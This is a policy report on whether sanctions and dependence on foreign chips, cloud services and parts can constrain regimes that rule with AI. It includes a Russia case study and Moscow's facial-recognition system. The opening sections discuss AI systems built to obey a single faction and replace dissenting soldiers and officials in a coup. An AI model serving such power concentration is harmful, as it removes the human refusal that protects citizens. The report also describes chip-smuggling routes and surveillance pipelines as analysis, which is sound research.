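# Sanctions and dependence on foreign chips, cloud services and spare parts as a limit on AI-enabled regimes

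## What a new regime's AI runs on and who can withhold it

A government that rules with the help of artificial intelligence depends on equipment that few countries can make. Its software runs on accelerators such as Nvidia's H100, which are chips built for AI calculations. Large systems need thousands of these chips, in data centres with a steady supply of electricity. Cameras, drones and robots need more chips, along with sensors, motors and batteries. Most states buy nearly all of this equipment abroad, and the governments of the countries that sell it, the supplier states, can forbid the sale. The United States and its allies have restricted such sales to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Myanmar and China, to varying degrees.

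The same tools also apply when a small group seizes power and then uses AI to keep it, a problem that has received less attention. If the group needs foreign equipment while it consolidates power, supplier states have some influence over whether it succeeds.

### Why new rulers would want AI

Seizing a capital can take very few people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana and the 60 who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. In an interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that most soldiers want to end up on the winning side and avoid bloodshed. A faction that captures the radio station and a few key buildings, then announces its victory, can therefore persuade the rest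 of the army that it has already won.

Holding power takes far more people than seizing it. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that returned the country to more democratic rule because dissatisfaction had spread so widely. Officers can occupy a ministry, but they still need clerks, engineers, police and taxpayers to cooperate.

Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators rely on soldiers to apply force, civil servants to carry out decisions and a broad workforce to keep the economy going, and that any of these people can refuse. AI could loosen that constraint, because a system built to obey one person would not refuse. In government offices, it could widen surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents, and use legal powers that now go unused for lack of staff. Drones and robots could replace soldiers who will not fire on a crowd. Strikes would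 be much less effective if machines could do the strikers' jobs.

Much of this argument concerns AI well beyond what existed when the report came out in April 2025, as Davidson and colleagues say explicitly. Surveillance requires far less advanced AI than replacing people does, and cameras and face-matching software already do part of it. Building robots that could replace police officers or soldiers at every task would require considerable technical progress. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring that below $1, but the lower cost would help a ruler only if the robots could do the job.

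The size of an AI workforce also depends directly on compute, the total calculating capacity its owner can use. Davidson and colleagues divide the capacity that the largest AI company might have in 2030, about 10²³ operations per second, by estimates of the human brain's capacity, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. This gives between one million and ten billion human-equivalent workers. On the same assumptions, a single H100 at 40 percent utilisation would support about 80 such workers using the lowest brain estimate and less than a hundredth of one using the highest. Any estimate of how many chips a regime would need is subject to the same uncertainty.

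Davidson and colleagues say little about foreign pressure after a coup. They note in a footnote that if the new leaders controlled only one state, external actors could stop them from locking in their rule indefinitely, unless treaties of non-interference prevented it. They do not explain how, and sanctions play no part in their argument. Their main concern is a coup in the country at the frontier of AI, which they take to be the United States now and possibly China later. Rulers of that country would have much of the AI industry at home, unlike rulers almost anywhere else. If rulers elsewhere replaced citizens who might disobey with machines, they would depend on foreign suppliers instead of their own people.

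### The supply chain, step by step

Unlike algorithms and know-how, compute does not spread easily, because it is physical and comes from a narrow, specialised supply chain. Egan (2025) makes this argument in *Global Compute and National Security* as part of a case for American control over compute.

The supply chain begins with chip design, where American firms lead by a wide margin. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest. Google's partner Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's accelerators in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI (2026) estimates have the same combined peak speed as two million Nvidia H100 chips. China has its own designs, chiefly Huawei's Ascend series, but makes them in smaller numbers.

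Manufacturing a chip requires lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers with light. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. *ASML’s Q4 Bookings Double Estimates, Cementing EUV Monopoly with €320–€400M Machines*, from the investor news service Rallies, puts ASML's share of the whole lithography market at about 90 percent and the price of its top systems at €320 million to €400 million each. ASML (2026) reported sales of €32.7 billion for 2025. ASML cannot expand quickly because it relies on specialist suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf, and chips from a new production line reach shops more than a year after the machine arrives, according to heise online's *Lithography systems* and a later heise online report. China bought 33 percent of the machines ASML sold in 2025, South Korea 25 percent, Taiwan 22 percent and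 the United States 12 percent, according to Tom's Hardware. The machines China bought were older types. A new regime without a chip industry could hardly build one at this level in its first years, so in practice it must buy finished accelerators.

The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the foundry market, which consists of factories that make chips to other firms' designs. It held 75 percent of that market in the third quarter of 2026, against 6 percent for Samsung of South Korea and 5 percent for China's SMIC, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). These shares cover simple chips as well as advanced ones. Advanced chips are in short supply. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines were fully booked in the second quarter. Even a buyer under no restrictions therefore has to compete for supply.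 Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre devices to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). This competition does not help a regime under American controls, because Intel is American and Samsung is based in a country allied with the United States.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep it working. Three firms supply this memory. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix of South Korea had 50 percent of the market, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The Chinese maker CXMT increased its share of ordinary working memory from 4 to 10 percent in a year, but Counterpoint lists no high-bandwidth share for it.

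The supply chain widens at server assembly. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble many of the world's AI servers, and American brands such as Dell and Supermicro sell them, but many other firms could do this work if they had the chips. Servers also pass through distributors and resellers, so a supplier state has more companies to monitor than it does at the foundry stage.

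Data centres need buildings, cooling and above all electricity, which are the inputs a regime can most easily provide for itself. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the world's AI chips came to more than 15 million H100-equivalents and required over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. That is roughly 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A country with spare gas or hydropower could power a modest data centre itself, though it would probably import the transformers and cooling plant. Egan notes that non-democratic states with capital, available energy and flexible regulation are already trying to build at the largest scale.

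A government can also rent computing power over the internet. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, whose data do not capture every owner. Several of them rent it out as cloud services. A customer who rents does not need to import chips, but the provider can close the account at short notice.

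Trained AI models are harder to withhold. American companies lead the field, and Davidson and colleagues report that, as of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific questions. But according to Egan, the Chinese firm DeepSeek released its R1 model little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its files and run them locally, and DeepSeek cannot take back a copy.

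Drones and robots depend on different suppliers. Chinese companies make most of the world's small civilian drones, lithium-ion battery cells and rare-earth magnets for electric motors, as well as many of the cameras and other sensors. The onboard chips are often American or European designs, but they are far simpler than an H100 and ordinary electronics distributors sell them. A regime that Washington and its allies had cut off from accelerators could therefore still buy drones, unless Beijing joined the restrictions.

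### How a rule made in Washington applies to a factory in Taiwan

An export control forbids or licenses the sale of particular goods, software or services to particular countries or buyers. If American controls stopped at the border they would achieve little here, because the most important factories are in Taiwan and South Korea. The foreign direct product rule, part of the regulations that the US Commerce Department administers, closes much of that gap. It places a foreign-made item under American export law when two conditions hold:

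- The item is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product.
- The item is going to a destination, buyer or use that the rule names.

Nearly every advanced chip meets the first condition. Designers around the world use software from the American firms Cadence and Synopsys, and foundries use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, also American. Suppose a company in a third country designs an accelerator, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a listed ministry orders it. No American firm has sold anything to the ministry, yet the seller needs an American licence. A foundry that ignored the requirement would risk prosecution and the loss of American machines, software and spare parts, which no leading chipmaker could easily do without. (A separate rule covers foreign goods with more than a set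 share of controlled American content, usually 25 percent.)

Sanctions target people, institutions and whole economies more than goods. A government may freeze a ministry's assets, ban payments to it or forbid all trade with the country, and banks may then refuse to process payments even for goods that no export control covers. Secondary sanctions penalise firms in third countries that deal with the target. Sanctions and export controls work best together, because a trader who finds a seller for a controlled chip may still be unable to find a bank to transfer the money.

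After a government falls, neither begins until officials in the supplier states decide to target the new rulers, and American policy has changed quickly. By Egan's account, Washington restricted chipmaking equipment for China as early as 2019 and AI chips for its adversaries in 2022, tightened the rules in each of the next three years, and in January 2025 capped compute exports to most of the world. It then rescinded the caps, and in May 2025 it announced a deal under which the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A new regime with something to offer might receive similar treatment. Egan also warns that smugglers have already brought controlled chips into China, and that heavy use of restrictions encourages other countries to look for suppliers outside American control.

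### Keeping, replacing and enlarging

Once controls are in force, their effect depends on whether the regime is trying to keep its existing equipment running, replace what breaks, or add more.

| Equipment | Keeping it running | Replacing it | Enlarging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in the regime's own data centres | Power, cooling and technicians; few deliveries from abroad | Imports to match failures | Bulk imports |
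| Rented cloud capacity | The provider's continuing consent | Another willing provider | More money and the same consent |
| Open-weight models | Nothing from the maker | A download | More accelerators to run them on |
| Drones and robots | A steady flow of batteries, motors and other parts | Whole machines, or kits to assemble | Factories as well as parts |

The effect of an import ban depends on how quickly a regime's equipment fails. If a fraction *f* of a stock fails each year and nothing replaces it, the share still working after *t* years is (1 − *f*)ᵗ. For illustration, 77 percent of machines would still work after five years if 5 percent failed each year, but only 3 percent would if half were lost each year, which is conceivable for drones in heavy use. The regime can also slow the decline by stripping some machines for parts to keep others working.

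Some equipment needs its maker's support just to keep working. ASML earned €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its revenue, from upgrading and maintaining chipmaking machines already in customers' factories, heise online reported. A data centre full of accelerators needs much less of this support, and may even become more useful as its hardware ages. Egan cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. Much of that progress reaches anyone who can download newer models, so a regime with a fixed stock of chips could still have better surveillance or administrative software two years later.

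Chip controls most obviously affect a regime's ability to expand its computing power, but this is also where their political value is easiest to overrate. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a government that could add none would soon fall far behind the leading powers. But citizens who might resist it do not own data centres, and a system large enough to track them this year will probably be large enough next year. A shortage of new chips threatens domestic control only if the regime does not yet have enough computing power to maintain it.

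Whether controls can limit a new regime depends largely on whether they take effect before it has consolidated power. Rulers who inherit working data centres, camera networks and a large drone fleet might need only to keep them running for a few years, so a ban on new accelerators could come too late to matter. A regime is much more exposed if it plans to replace a disloyal police force with machines it has yet to buy, because supplier states can intervene while the plan still depends on deliveries.

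## Russia's AI data centres since 2022

When foreign suppliers cut Russia off in 2022, it had far more to fall back on than most new regimes would. It already had large data centres, supercomputers for training AI models and two companies that designed their own processors. Its main AI developers, the internet company Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sberbank, had money and skilled engineers, and China was willing to keep trading. But Russia had no factory that could make advanced chips.

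Data centres in Russia serve political control as well as business. The Insider, a Russian investigative news outlet, reported that new data centres were laying the groundwork for closer surveillance and a "sovereign internet" free of foreign influence. Russia's data-centre market grew from $319 million in 2018 to $820 million in 2022, partly because Russian law requires companies to store users' data inside the country.

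### The 2022 controls and Russia's own processors

The United States announced its export controls on 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and applied the foreign direct product rule to Russia as a whole. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a study for the KSE Institute in Kyiv, lists the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore among the other jurisdictions that imposed controls. TSMC, ASML and all three makers of high-bandwidth memory are based inside this coalition. However, South Korea and Taiwan still reported meaningful exports of war-critical goods to Russia until early 2023.

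Russia's own processor designs depended on a foreign manufacturer. According to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*, TSMC made both MCST's Elbrus line and Baikal Electronics' Baikal line in Taiwan. TSMC suspended shipments just after the invasion. In June 2022 Taiwan banned the export to Russia of processors with clock speeds above 25 megahertz or arithmetic units wider than 32 bits, among other thresholds. An ordinary laptop processor runs at several thousand megahertz, so the ban covered practically every modern design.

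Baikal Electronics froze production of its server processor, the Baikal-S, and more than 300,000 finished or part-finished processors stayed in Taiwan. Maksut Shadaev, the minister for digital development, acknowledged in December 2022 that Russia owned the designs and documentation but had no factory that could make the chips.

The government then explored moving production to SMIC and Hua Hong, two Chinese foundries. A chip's layout has to fit one particular factory's process, so a move would have required an almost complete redesign. The plan did not reach that stage. The Russia Program reports that the Chinese companies were unwilling to make chips for Russia because they feared American secondary sanctions, even though China's government had not joined the coalition.

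Losing Elbrus and Baikal chips removed the nearest thing Russia had to a domestic base for its data centres, though it did not directly reduce the supply of AI accelerators because these chips are general-purpose processors. Four years later, there was still no Russian accelerator. CNews' *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России* (2026) reported that in October 2026 a government working group proposed allowing foreign graphics processors in the certified systems that run critical infrastructure and state services, because there were no domestic ones.

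### Nvidia servers through third countries

Russia's supercomputers for training AI date from before the war and contain older Nvidia chips, according to *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Nvidia unveiled the H100 in March 2022, so no machine finished before the invasion could have contained it. Russia could keep running the older chips without Nvidia's consent, but it could not legally buy their successors.

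Reuters states that American sanctions halted imports of the chips needed for training AI models, but only legal trade stopped. Smaller consignments kept arriving through intermediaries. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reported that shipping records showed Dell servers with H100 chips reaching Russia through Malaysia and India.

Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, found from customs data that Russian companies have bought more than €100 million of Nvidia products since the invasion, most of them on American or EU sanctions lists, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*. More than 300 companies supplied them, including firms in the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China, and most of these made a single sale. Washington or Brussels later sanctioned nearly 80 of the suppliers, according to UNN's *российские компании приобрели компоненты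 Nvidia на сумму свыше €100 млн* (2026). Sanctioning a supplier after its only sale does little to prevent further sales by others.

The threat of prosecution can have more effect. Finnish authorities have charged the head of one intermediary with violating sanctions. RBC-Ukraine also describes an investigation by Gamers Nexus into a channel that carried H100 and H200 accelerators to Russia through Chinese shell companies. When the channel became public in late 2026, the intermediaries ran short of stock and tried to order from an independent American IT company, which refused because of the risk of criminal charges.

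In October 2026 Oleg Lyubimov, executive director of the Russian cloud company Selectel, said that a server with Nvidia accelerators for modern AI models cost at least $1 million in Russia, against $450,000 to $500,000 in the United States (Antipov, 2026, *Серверы с NVIDIA для российского ИИ подорожали до миллиона долларов*). At those prices, €100 million would buy very roughly 100 to 250 servers. Such a server typically holds eight accelerators, so this amounts to 800 to 2,000 chips over nearly five years, compared with the 500,000 a year allowed under the United Arab Emirates' 2025 deal with Washington.

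This is only a rough guide. Servers cost less in earlier years, so the same money may have bought more of them. But Yle's total covers all Nvidia products, including components like those Ukrainian intelligence has found in Russian drones.

The customs total is also likely to be too low. The Insider's *Covering their trail* found that around 180 categories of sanctioned goods, including computers and integrated circuits, disappeared from Russia's central customs database at the end of 2024. Importers that had specialised in microchips also disappeared from the records, although tax data gave no sign that they had closed or shrunk. Any count based on Russian customs records will therefore miss most deliveries in 2025 and 2026. Earlier records may have gaps too. According to TrendForce, Anton Gromov, an executive at a Russian technology firm, said that processors often do not appear on delivery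 documents. Some Russian companies told reporters that chip supply was not a problem and that availability had improved for a third year.

Kodik, a Russian firm, is much gloomier about parallel imports, which are branded goods that traders bring in through third countries without the maker's consent. It estimated that thousands of servers with graphics processors arrived this way in 2024 and only tens in 2026, according to CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026). Delivery times rose from two months to six.

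Kodik's figure for 2024 is hard to reconcile with Yle's total. Even at half the American price that Lyubimov quotes, 2,000 servers would have cost $450 million to $500 million, several times what Yle found for the whole war. Most of the servers Kodik counted may have held only one or two cheap graphics cards, the customs records may have missed most of the trade, or both. Kodik's and Selectel's figures come from companies in the market, and nobody has published an independent count of accelerators entering Russia, so the direction of change is more certain than its size.

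If Kodik is even roughly right, thousands of servers still arrived two years after the controls took effect in 2022, and the collapse came only in the third or fourth year. Lyubimov says that Nvidia tightened its export checks in mid-2026 and began to follow shipments more closely. Delivery to Russia remained possible, but getting round the restrictions became more expensive. Two or three years of weak enforcement might be long enough for a new regime to buy what it needs for domestic control. The delay may not be as long elsewhere, however, because supplier states and chipmakers have learned a good deal about these routes from the Russian case.

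### What trade statistics show about volumes and mark-ups

Two studies look at sanctioned goods without separating out accelerators. Risinger and Hilgenstock used exports reported by Russia's trading partners instead of Russian customs records. They tracked 50 types of goods on the coalition's "common high priority" list of items critical to Russian arms production, from integrated circuits to machine tools. They estimate that their data cover 97 to 98 percent of Russia's imports of these goods. However, the data include no figures from the United Arab Emirates and only partial figures from Hong Kong, both of which matter for re-exported electronics.

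They found that the value of Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half and stayed low for a long time, even though arms production had increased demand. Direct deliveries from the coalition almost disappeared. China's share rose from 25–30 percent before the war to 75–85 percent.

For chips, however, Hong Kong rather than mainland China replaced the coalition's deliveries in two important categories: processors and controllers, and other integrated circuits. Risinger and Hilgenstock think this could mean that most of the chips are still made by coalition companies and reach Russia by a longer route. If so, Russia would still be exposed to better enforcement in the countries where those companies are based.

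In 2025 Russia also paid China about four times what China's other customers paid for goods on the list. The premium was smallest for integrated circuits, communications equipment and related electronics. In 2021, Russia was already paying China more than other buyers did. Across all its suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices was under 50 percent for most of the war and seems to have declined recently. Risinger and Hilgenstock caution that these results depend heavily on method, and they make no claim about causes.

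A study by the Bank of Finland Institute for Emerging Economies compared prices over time instead of between customers and arrived at a lower figure. Ma (2025) reports in *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* that the median price Russia paid for sanctioned goods from China rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for sanctioned goods from other countries. Turkish sellers charged Russia 25 to 55 percent more than they charged buyers elsewhere.

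The Finnish researchers use ball bearings to show how values can mislead. The value of China's bearing exports to Russia rose by 76 percent over those years, while the quantity fell by 13 percent. Where prices rose like this, dollar figures overstate what Russia obtained, and imports that halved in value may have fallen further in quantity.

Selectel's gap of at least 100 percent for AI servers is within the range of these mark-ups, which makes it easier to believe. Lyubimov has an interest in the comparison, though, because Selectel rents out servers and he was arguing that renting is a better deal than buying.

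### Sanctions and the price of memory

Sanctions explain only part of the rise in Russian server prices, because memory became far more expensive worldwide at the same time. Antipov collected estimates of changes over roughly a year to October 2026 from Selectel and two other Russian cloud companies, Linx Cloud and Reg.oblako.

| Item | Price compared with a year earlier | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
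| Average server | More than 2 times | Selectel |
| Memory modules | 5 to 7 times | Selectel |
| Server with 1,536 gigabytes of memory | 4 to 5 times | Linx Cloud |
| Some solid-state drives | Up to 10 times | Linx Cloud |
| Some solid-state drives | 5 to 6 times | Reg.oblako |
| Graphics accelerators | About 2 times | Reg.oblako |
| Cloud services | 10 to 15 percent more | Selectel |

Memory used to make up 20 to 25 percent of the cost of a server, according to Lyubimov. At a 20 percent share, memory at five times its old price makes the whole server 80 percent more expensive. At a 25 percent share and seven times the old price, the increase is 150 percent. Memory alone could thus raise the price of an ordinary server to between 1.8 and 2.5 times its old level, which is consistent with Lyubimov's "more than two times". He adds that the situation is similar worldwide. That leaves hardly any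 of the price rise for ordinary servers to attribute to sanctions.

Higher memory prices do not explain why AI servers cost more in Russia than in the United States, since American buyers pay them too. The gap is at least $500,000 per server, and most of it presumably reflects the cost and risk of bringing a forbidden product into Russia, though import taxes and ordinary dealers' profits may account for some of it. The controls therefore work like a tax of 100 percent or more, which cuts the number of AI servers that a given budget can buy by at least half. A government that values the servers highly enough can pay such a tax, but the shortage of sellers suggested by Kodik's figures is harder to overcome.

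Sanctions did less damage to the wider server market. Russian buyers spent 180 billion roubles on servers in 2025, 30 percent more than in 2024, but received the same number of machines, 140,000 to 150,000, according to estimates by the Russian manufacturer Fplus in CNews' *Российский парадокс. Продажи серверов за год выросли на треть* (2026). Another manufacturer, Yadro, confirmed the spending but not the number of machines. State purchases made up about 65 percent of the market, and the number of unfulfilled state contracts fell. Ministries could evidently still buy ordinary servers for databases and office software, but at a higher price.

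### Credit, electricity and Russia's own import rules

Borrowing costs added to the problem. ServerNews' *Рост облачного рынка России резко замедлился* (2026) attributes a sharp slowdown in the cloud market to a lack of hardware and cheap credit. Market revenue grew by 13.6 percent in the first half of 2026, to 123 billion roubles, according to the consultancy iKS-Consulting. Russia's central bank had raised its key interest rate to 21 percent in late 2024 to contain wartime inflation.

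High interest rates multiply the cost of the sanctions mark-up. A Russian company that borrows $1 million at 20 percent to buy an AI server owes $200,000 in interest in the first year. An American company that borrows $475,000 at 5 percent for the same server owes about $24,000. These figures are illustrative, but they show how high interest can make a server unprofitable for a private company even when its price has only doubled. A state that pays from its budget is less sensitive to this.

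Electricity supply constrains large sites. At Sberbank's AI conference in November 2026, President Vladimir Putin named shortages of power, grid capacity and complex components as bottlenecks. The Russia Program puts the grid-connected capacity of Russian data centres at about 2.6 gigawatts in April 2024, around 1 percent of the country's generating capacity. Finding land for a 60-megawatt data centre in Moscow or St Petersburg could take three years, and the price of rack space in Moscow rose 35 percent in 2024.

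However, a shortage of electricity cannot explain why so few AI servers arrived. A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts at full load. A thousand of these servers would need 10 megawatts, or perhaps 13 with cooling, which is half a percent of the capacity Russian data centres already had in 2024. One 60-megawatt site could house more than four thousand. Electricity would limit Russia's AI only if Russia could buy far more chips than any import estimate for 2026.

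Sanctions made Russia dependent on grey imports, but the Russian government helped cause one shortage by restricting them. Since 2022 Russia has allowed parallel imports of listed brands. In 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Trade removed the two leading Korean memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, from the list. Importers then needed their consent, which companies from a country in the sanctions coalition were unlikely to give. A shortage of memory and other equipment followed, as CNews' *Закрученные гайки привели к дефициту «железа» и памяти в России* (2026) reported in October. Data centres suffered most. The government could reverse its decision, and a working group under its AI subcommission was soon preparing to relax the rule.

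### The October 2026 drone strikes

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones damaged Russian data centres much faster than sanctions had. They hit three of Yandex's six data centres, in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Two stopped operating, and the third lost several modules. Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. The outages also affected other companies' websites and Yandex's users abroad. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes major disruption to daily life.

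Drones hit Sberbank's facilities the same month. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that the sites hit in October held roughly 11 percent of Russia's data-centre capacity. By 11 November the companies had restored most services, though the newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex recovered about 97 percent of the affected cloud customers' data and permanently lost the rest.

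Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) presented the strikes as a setback for Russian AI specifically. However, the 11 percent figure covers data centres of every kind, and the companies keep details of their sites confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many AI accelerators were destroyed.

The strikes and the sanctions probably reinforce each other. Export controls did not take any working accelerators out of service, but an operator hit by a drone strike has to replace what it lost at twice the American price and with the six-month wait that Kodik reports. A new regime at peace with its neighbours would not face this problem, and the losses of October 2026 should not be counted as an achievement of sanctions.

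### The search for Chinese chips and computing abroad

Sberbank tried to find another supplier. Its chief executive, German Gref, visited China in May 2026 to discuss access to the most advanced Chinese-made chips, but a person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive. Reuters did not report why. Chinese accelerators were in short supply even in China, where Huawei could not make enough, and a seller would also have had to consider American penalties, as SMIC and Hua Hong did.

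China has little commercial reason to take that risk. Russia buys only 3 percent of China's goods exports, according to a Capital Economics note that Ma cites, while China supplies half of Russia's imports. A new regime that relies on Beijing as an alternative to Washington would probably be in an even weaker position than Russia, since few would offer China as large a market or as useful an ally.

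After the drone strikes, Moscow also looked for computing capacity abroad. Vedomosti's *Путин разрешил временно использовать мощности зарубежных дата-центров* (2026) reported on 2 November that Putin had signed a decree permitting the temporary use of foreign data centres. According to Открытые системы's *Путин разрешил временно использовать вычислительные мощности за рубежом* (2026), the foreign capacity must support information services in Russia, and a government subcommission must approve its use in agreement with the FSB, the domestic security service. The decree also requires private data centres to keep 10 percent of their space and capacity in reserve, but exempts state bodies and state enterprises.

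This was a concession from a government that had spent years forcing companies to keep data in Russia, where the police can access it and foreign governments can't easily reach it. Data stored abroad is less protected, because the host country can inspect the server or switch it off. In the short term, the reserve requirement also makes capacity harder to find, since it takes a tenth of private data-centre space off the market.

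Kazakhstan is the most obvious host. It borders Russia and trades with both China and the West, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev has called Yandex its biggest employer. It may soon have the chips too. In October 2026 Freedom Holding, a large Kazakh financial group, announced a $2 billion AI hub and an order for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 accelerators. At eight per server, that would be up to 2,400 chips, more than the highest estimate of what Yle's €100 million could have bought. In November Tokayev told Putin that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in Kazakhstan's market.

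Despite this welcome, Sberbank and Yandex have not said whether they will move any services abroad, and Reuters does not report that Freedom Holding has offered them capacity. Freedom Holding has strong reasons to be careful. Its founder, Timur Turlov, gave up Russian citizenship and cut business ties with Russia in 2022, and the hub depends on further deliveries from Nvidia. Washington placed Sberbank under blocking sanctions in 2022 and could threaten to stop those deliveries if Russian customers used the machines. It would first have to detect that use, which is harder when customers connect over the internet than when equipment crosses a border.

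Risinger and Hilgenstock found little evidence that coalition goods reach Russia on a large scale through its customs union with Kazakhstan and other countries. Network switches and routers were an exception, because coalition exports of these to the union's other members increased after 2022. Kazakhstan is the most common destination in cases where circumvention through the union is suspected.

### More work from the accelerators already there

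Russian use of AI computing grew quickly despite these constraints. Consumption of cloud services with graphics processors rose 507 percent, to about six times its earlier level, between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to a Reg.oblako study cited in ServerNews' *Спрос на GPU-инфраструктуру в России за год взлетел в шесть раз* (2026). It grew mainly because companies adopted ready-made AI services.

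The 507 percent figure comes from a provider with capacity to sell, and growth from a small base produces large percentages. Открытые системы's *Selectel* (2026) gives a fuller estimate, by Selectel and the analysts Apple Hills Digital, which put the Russian market for AI cloud services at 65.5 billion roubles (around $800 million) in 2025. The providers' own groups accounted for 62 percent of that, and outside customers spent only 24.7 billion roubles. Черкесова's *Рынок облачных сервисов для ИИ в России достиг 65,5 млрд рублей* reports from the same study that the graphics processor segment might grow by nearly 35 percent a year, far below 507 percent.

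Usage can rise while imports fall if existing accelerators were idle part of the time. A company that owns a server may run it for only a few hours a day, whereas a cloud provider can rent the same machine to several customers in turn. Servers that arrived in 2024 will also have taken some time to go into service. Igor Dorofeev, who heads a Russian association of data-centre companies, told Antipov's publication that cloud prices rose so little because of competition and because many services still run on hardware from before the price rise.

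The modest rise in cloud tariffs suggests that Russia had not run out of computing power by October 2026. Lyubimov put the average increase at only 10 to 15 percent, and rents would have jumped if customers had been competing fiercely for a shrinking stock of machines. However, that average covers all cloud services, so tariffs for accelerators may have risen more, and customers' limited ability to pay also held prices down. The strain should increase as providers replace old machines at the new prices, and Lyubimov expects tariffs to rise eventually as a result.

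Export controls did the most harm to large-scale training, which requires thousands of modern accelerators working together. The Russia Program concludes that Russian companies can adapt existing models on small clusters but cannot train large ones from scratch. Many therefore start from Chinese open-weight models. Running a finished model takes far less hardware, and a provider can add capacity a few servers at a time. In 2026, the common uses of Russia's rented accelerators already included speech analysis and computer vision, which are as useful to police as to businesses.

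## Moscow's facial-recognition network

Moscow's cameras are a good test of whether the chip shortage weakened political control, because police were already using them against protesters before the 2022 export controls. The network was still running in late November 2026. Lenta.ru's *Путин объяснил снижение преступности в Москве* (2026) reports that, at Sberbank's AI conference that month, Mayor Sergei Sobyanin told Putin that face recognition had become fundamental to the city's security, and Putin agreed that it helped a great deal.

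### From the camera to the police officer

Cameras on streets, in courtyards and at building entrances send video to the Unified Data Storage Centre, the city's hub for collecting and analysing it, as Troitskiy explains in *On New Methods, Regulations, and Technologies for Surveillance of Foreign Citizens*, a report for the human rights organisation Memorial. The metro uses a video analytics system called Sfera. Face-matching systems of this kind generally work in four steps:

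1. A small neural network finds the faces in a video frame, follows each one from frame to frame and keeps the sharpest view.
2. A second network converts that view into a template, a list of perhaps 512 numbers. Its developers train it so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists and photographs of different people do not.
3. The software compares the template with those of everyone on a watch list. A common measure of similarity between templates **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them, **a**·**b** / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖), which comes close to 1 for two good pictures of one face.
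4. If the score passes a threshold that the operator has chosen, the software alerts the police, who go to the camera's location and stop the person.

The choice of threshold strongly affects how many false alerts the police receive. If five million people pass the cameras in a day and the watch list has 10,000 names, the software makes 50 billion comparisons. A false match rate of one in a million would produce 50,000 false alerts a day, while a rate of one in a billion would produce 50. A general accuracy figure, such as the "over 99 percent" that www1.ru's *FindFace Multi by NtechLab* (2026) gives for one Russian product, is therefore hard to interpret without the false match rate.

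### What Reuters found in 2023

Lena Masri and colleagues at Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases for *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent* (March 2023). They found that the cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of whom police had detained in 2021 after anti-government demonstrations.

After the invasion of Ukraine, the police began to use the same cameras to stop people before they could protest. OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors repression, counted at least 141 preventive detentions in 2022. Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the Moscow metro, and all but one understood from the officers that facial recognition had flagged them. Officers held them for between 10 minutes and 18 hours and charged none of them. One of them, Andrey Chernyshov, was a bank employee who had stood alone in a square with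 a "No War" poster. Police detained him twice on one day in May 2022 and again in June, August and September. He then left the country.

Police also made such stops after Putin announced a mass draft in September 2022. But the people Masri describes were critics of the war, and the article gives no case in which the cameras caught a draft evader.

This change in 2022 required a new watch list and new orders to the police, but no new chips. Although the system led to only 141 known preventive detentions in a year, it can frighten many more people, because anyone who has attended a protest may expect to be stopped at the next metro gate.

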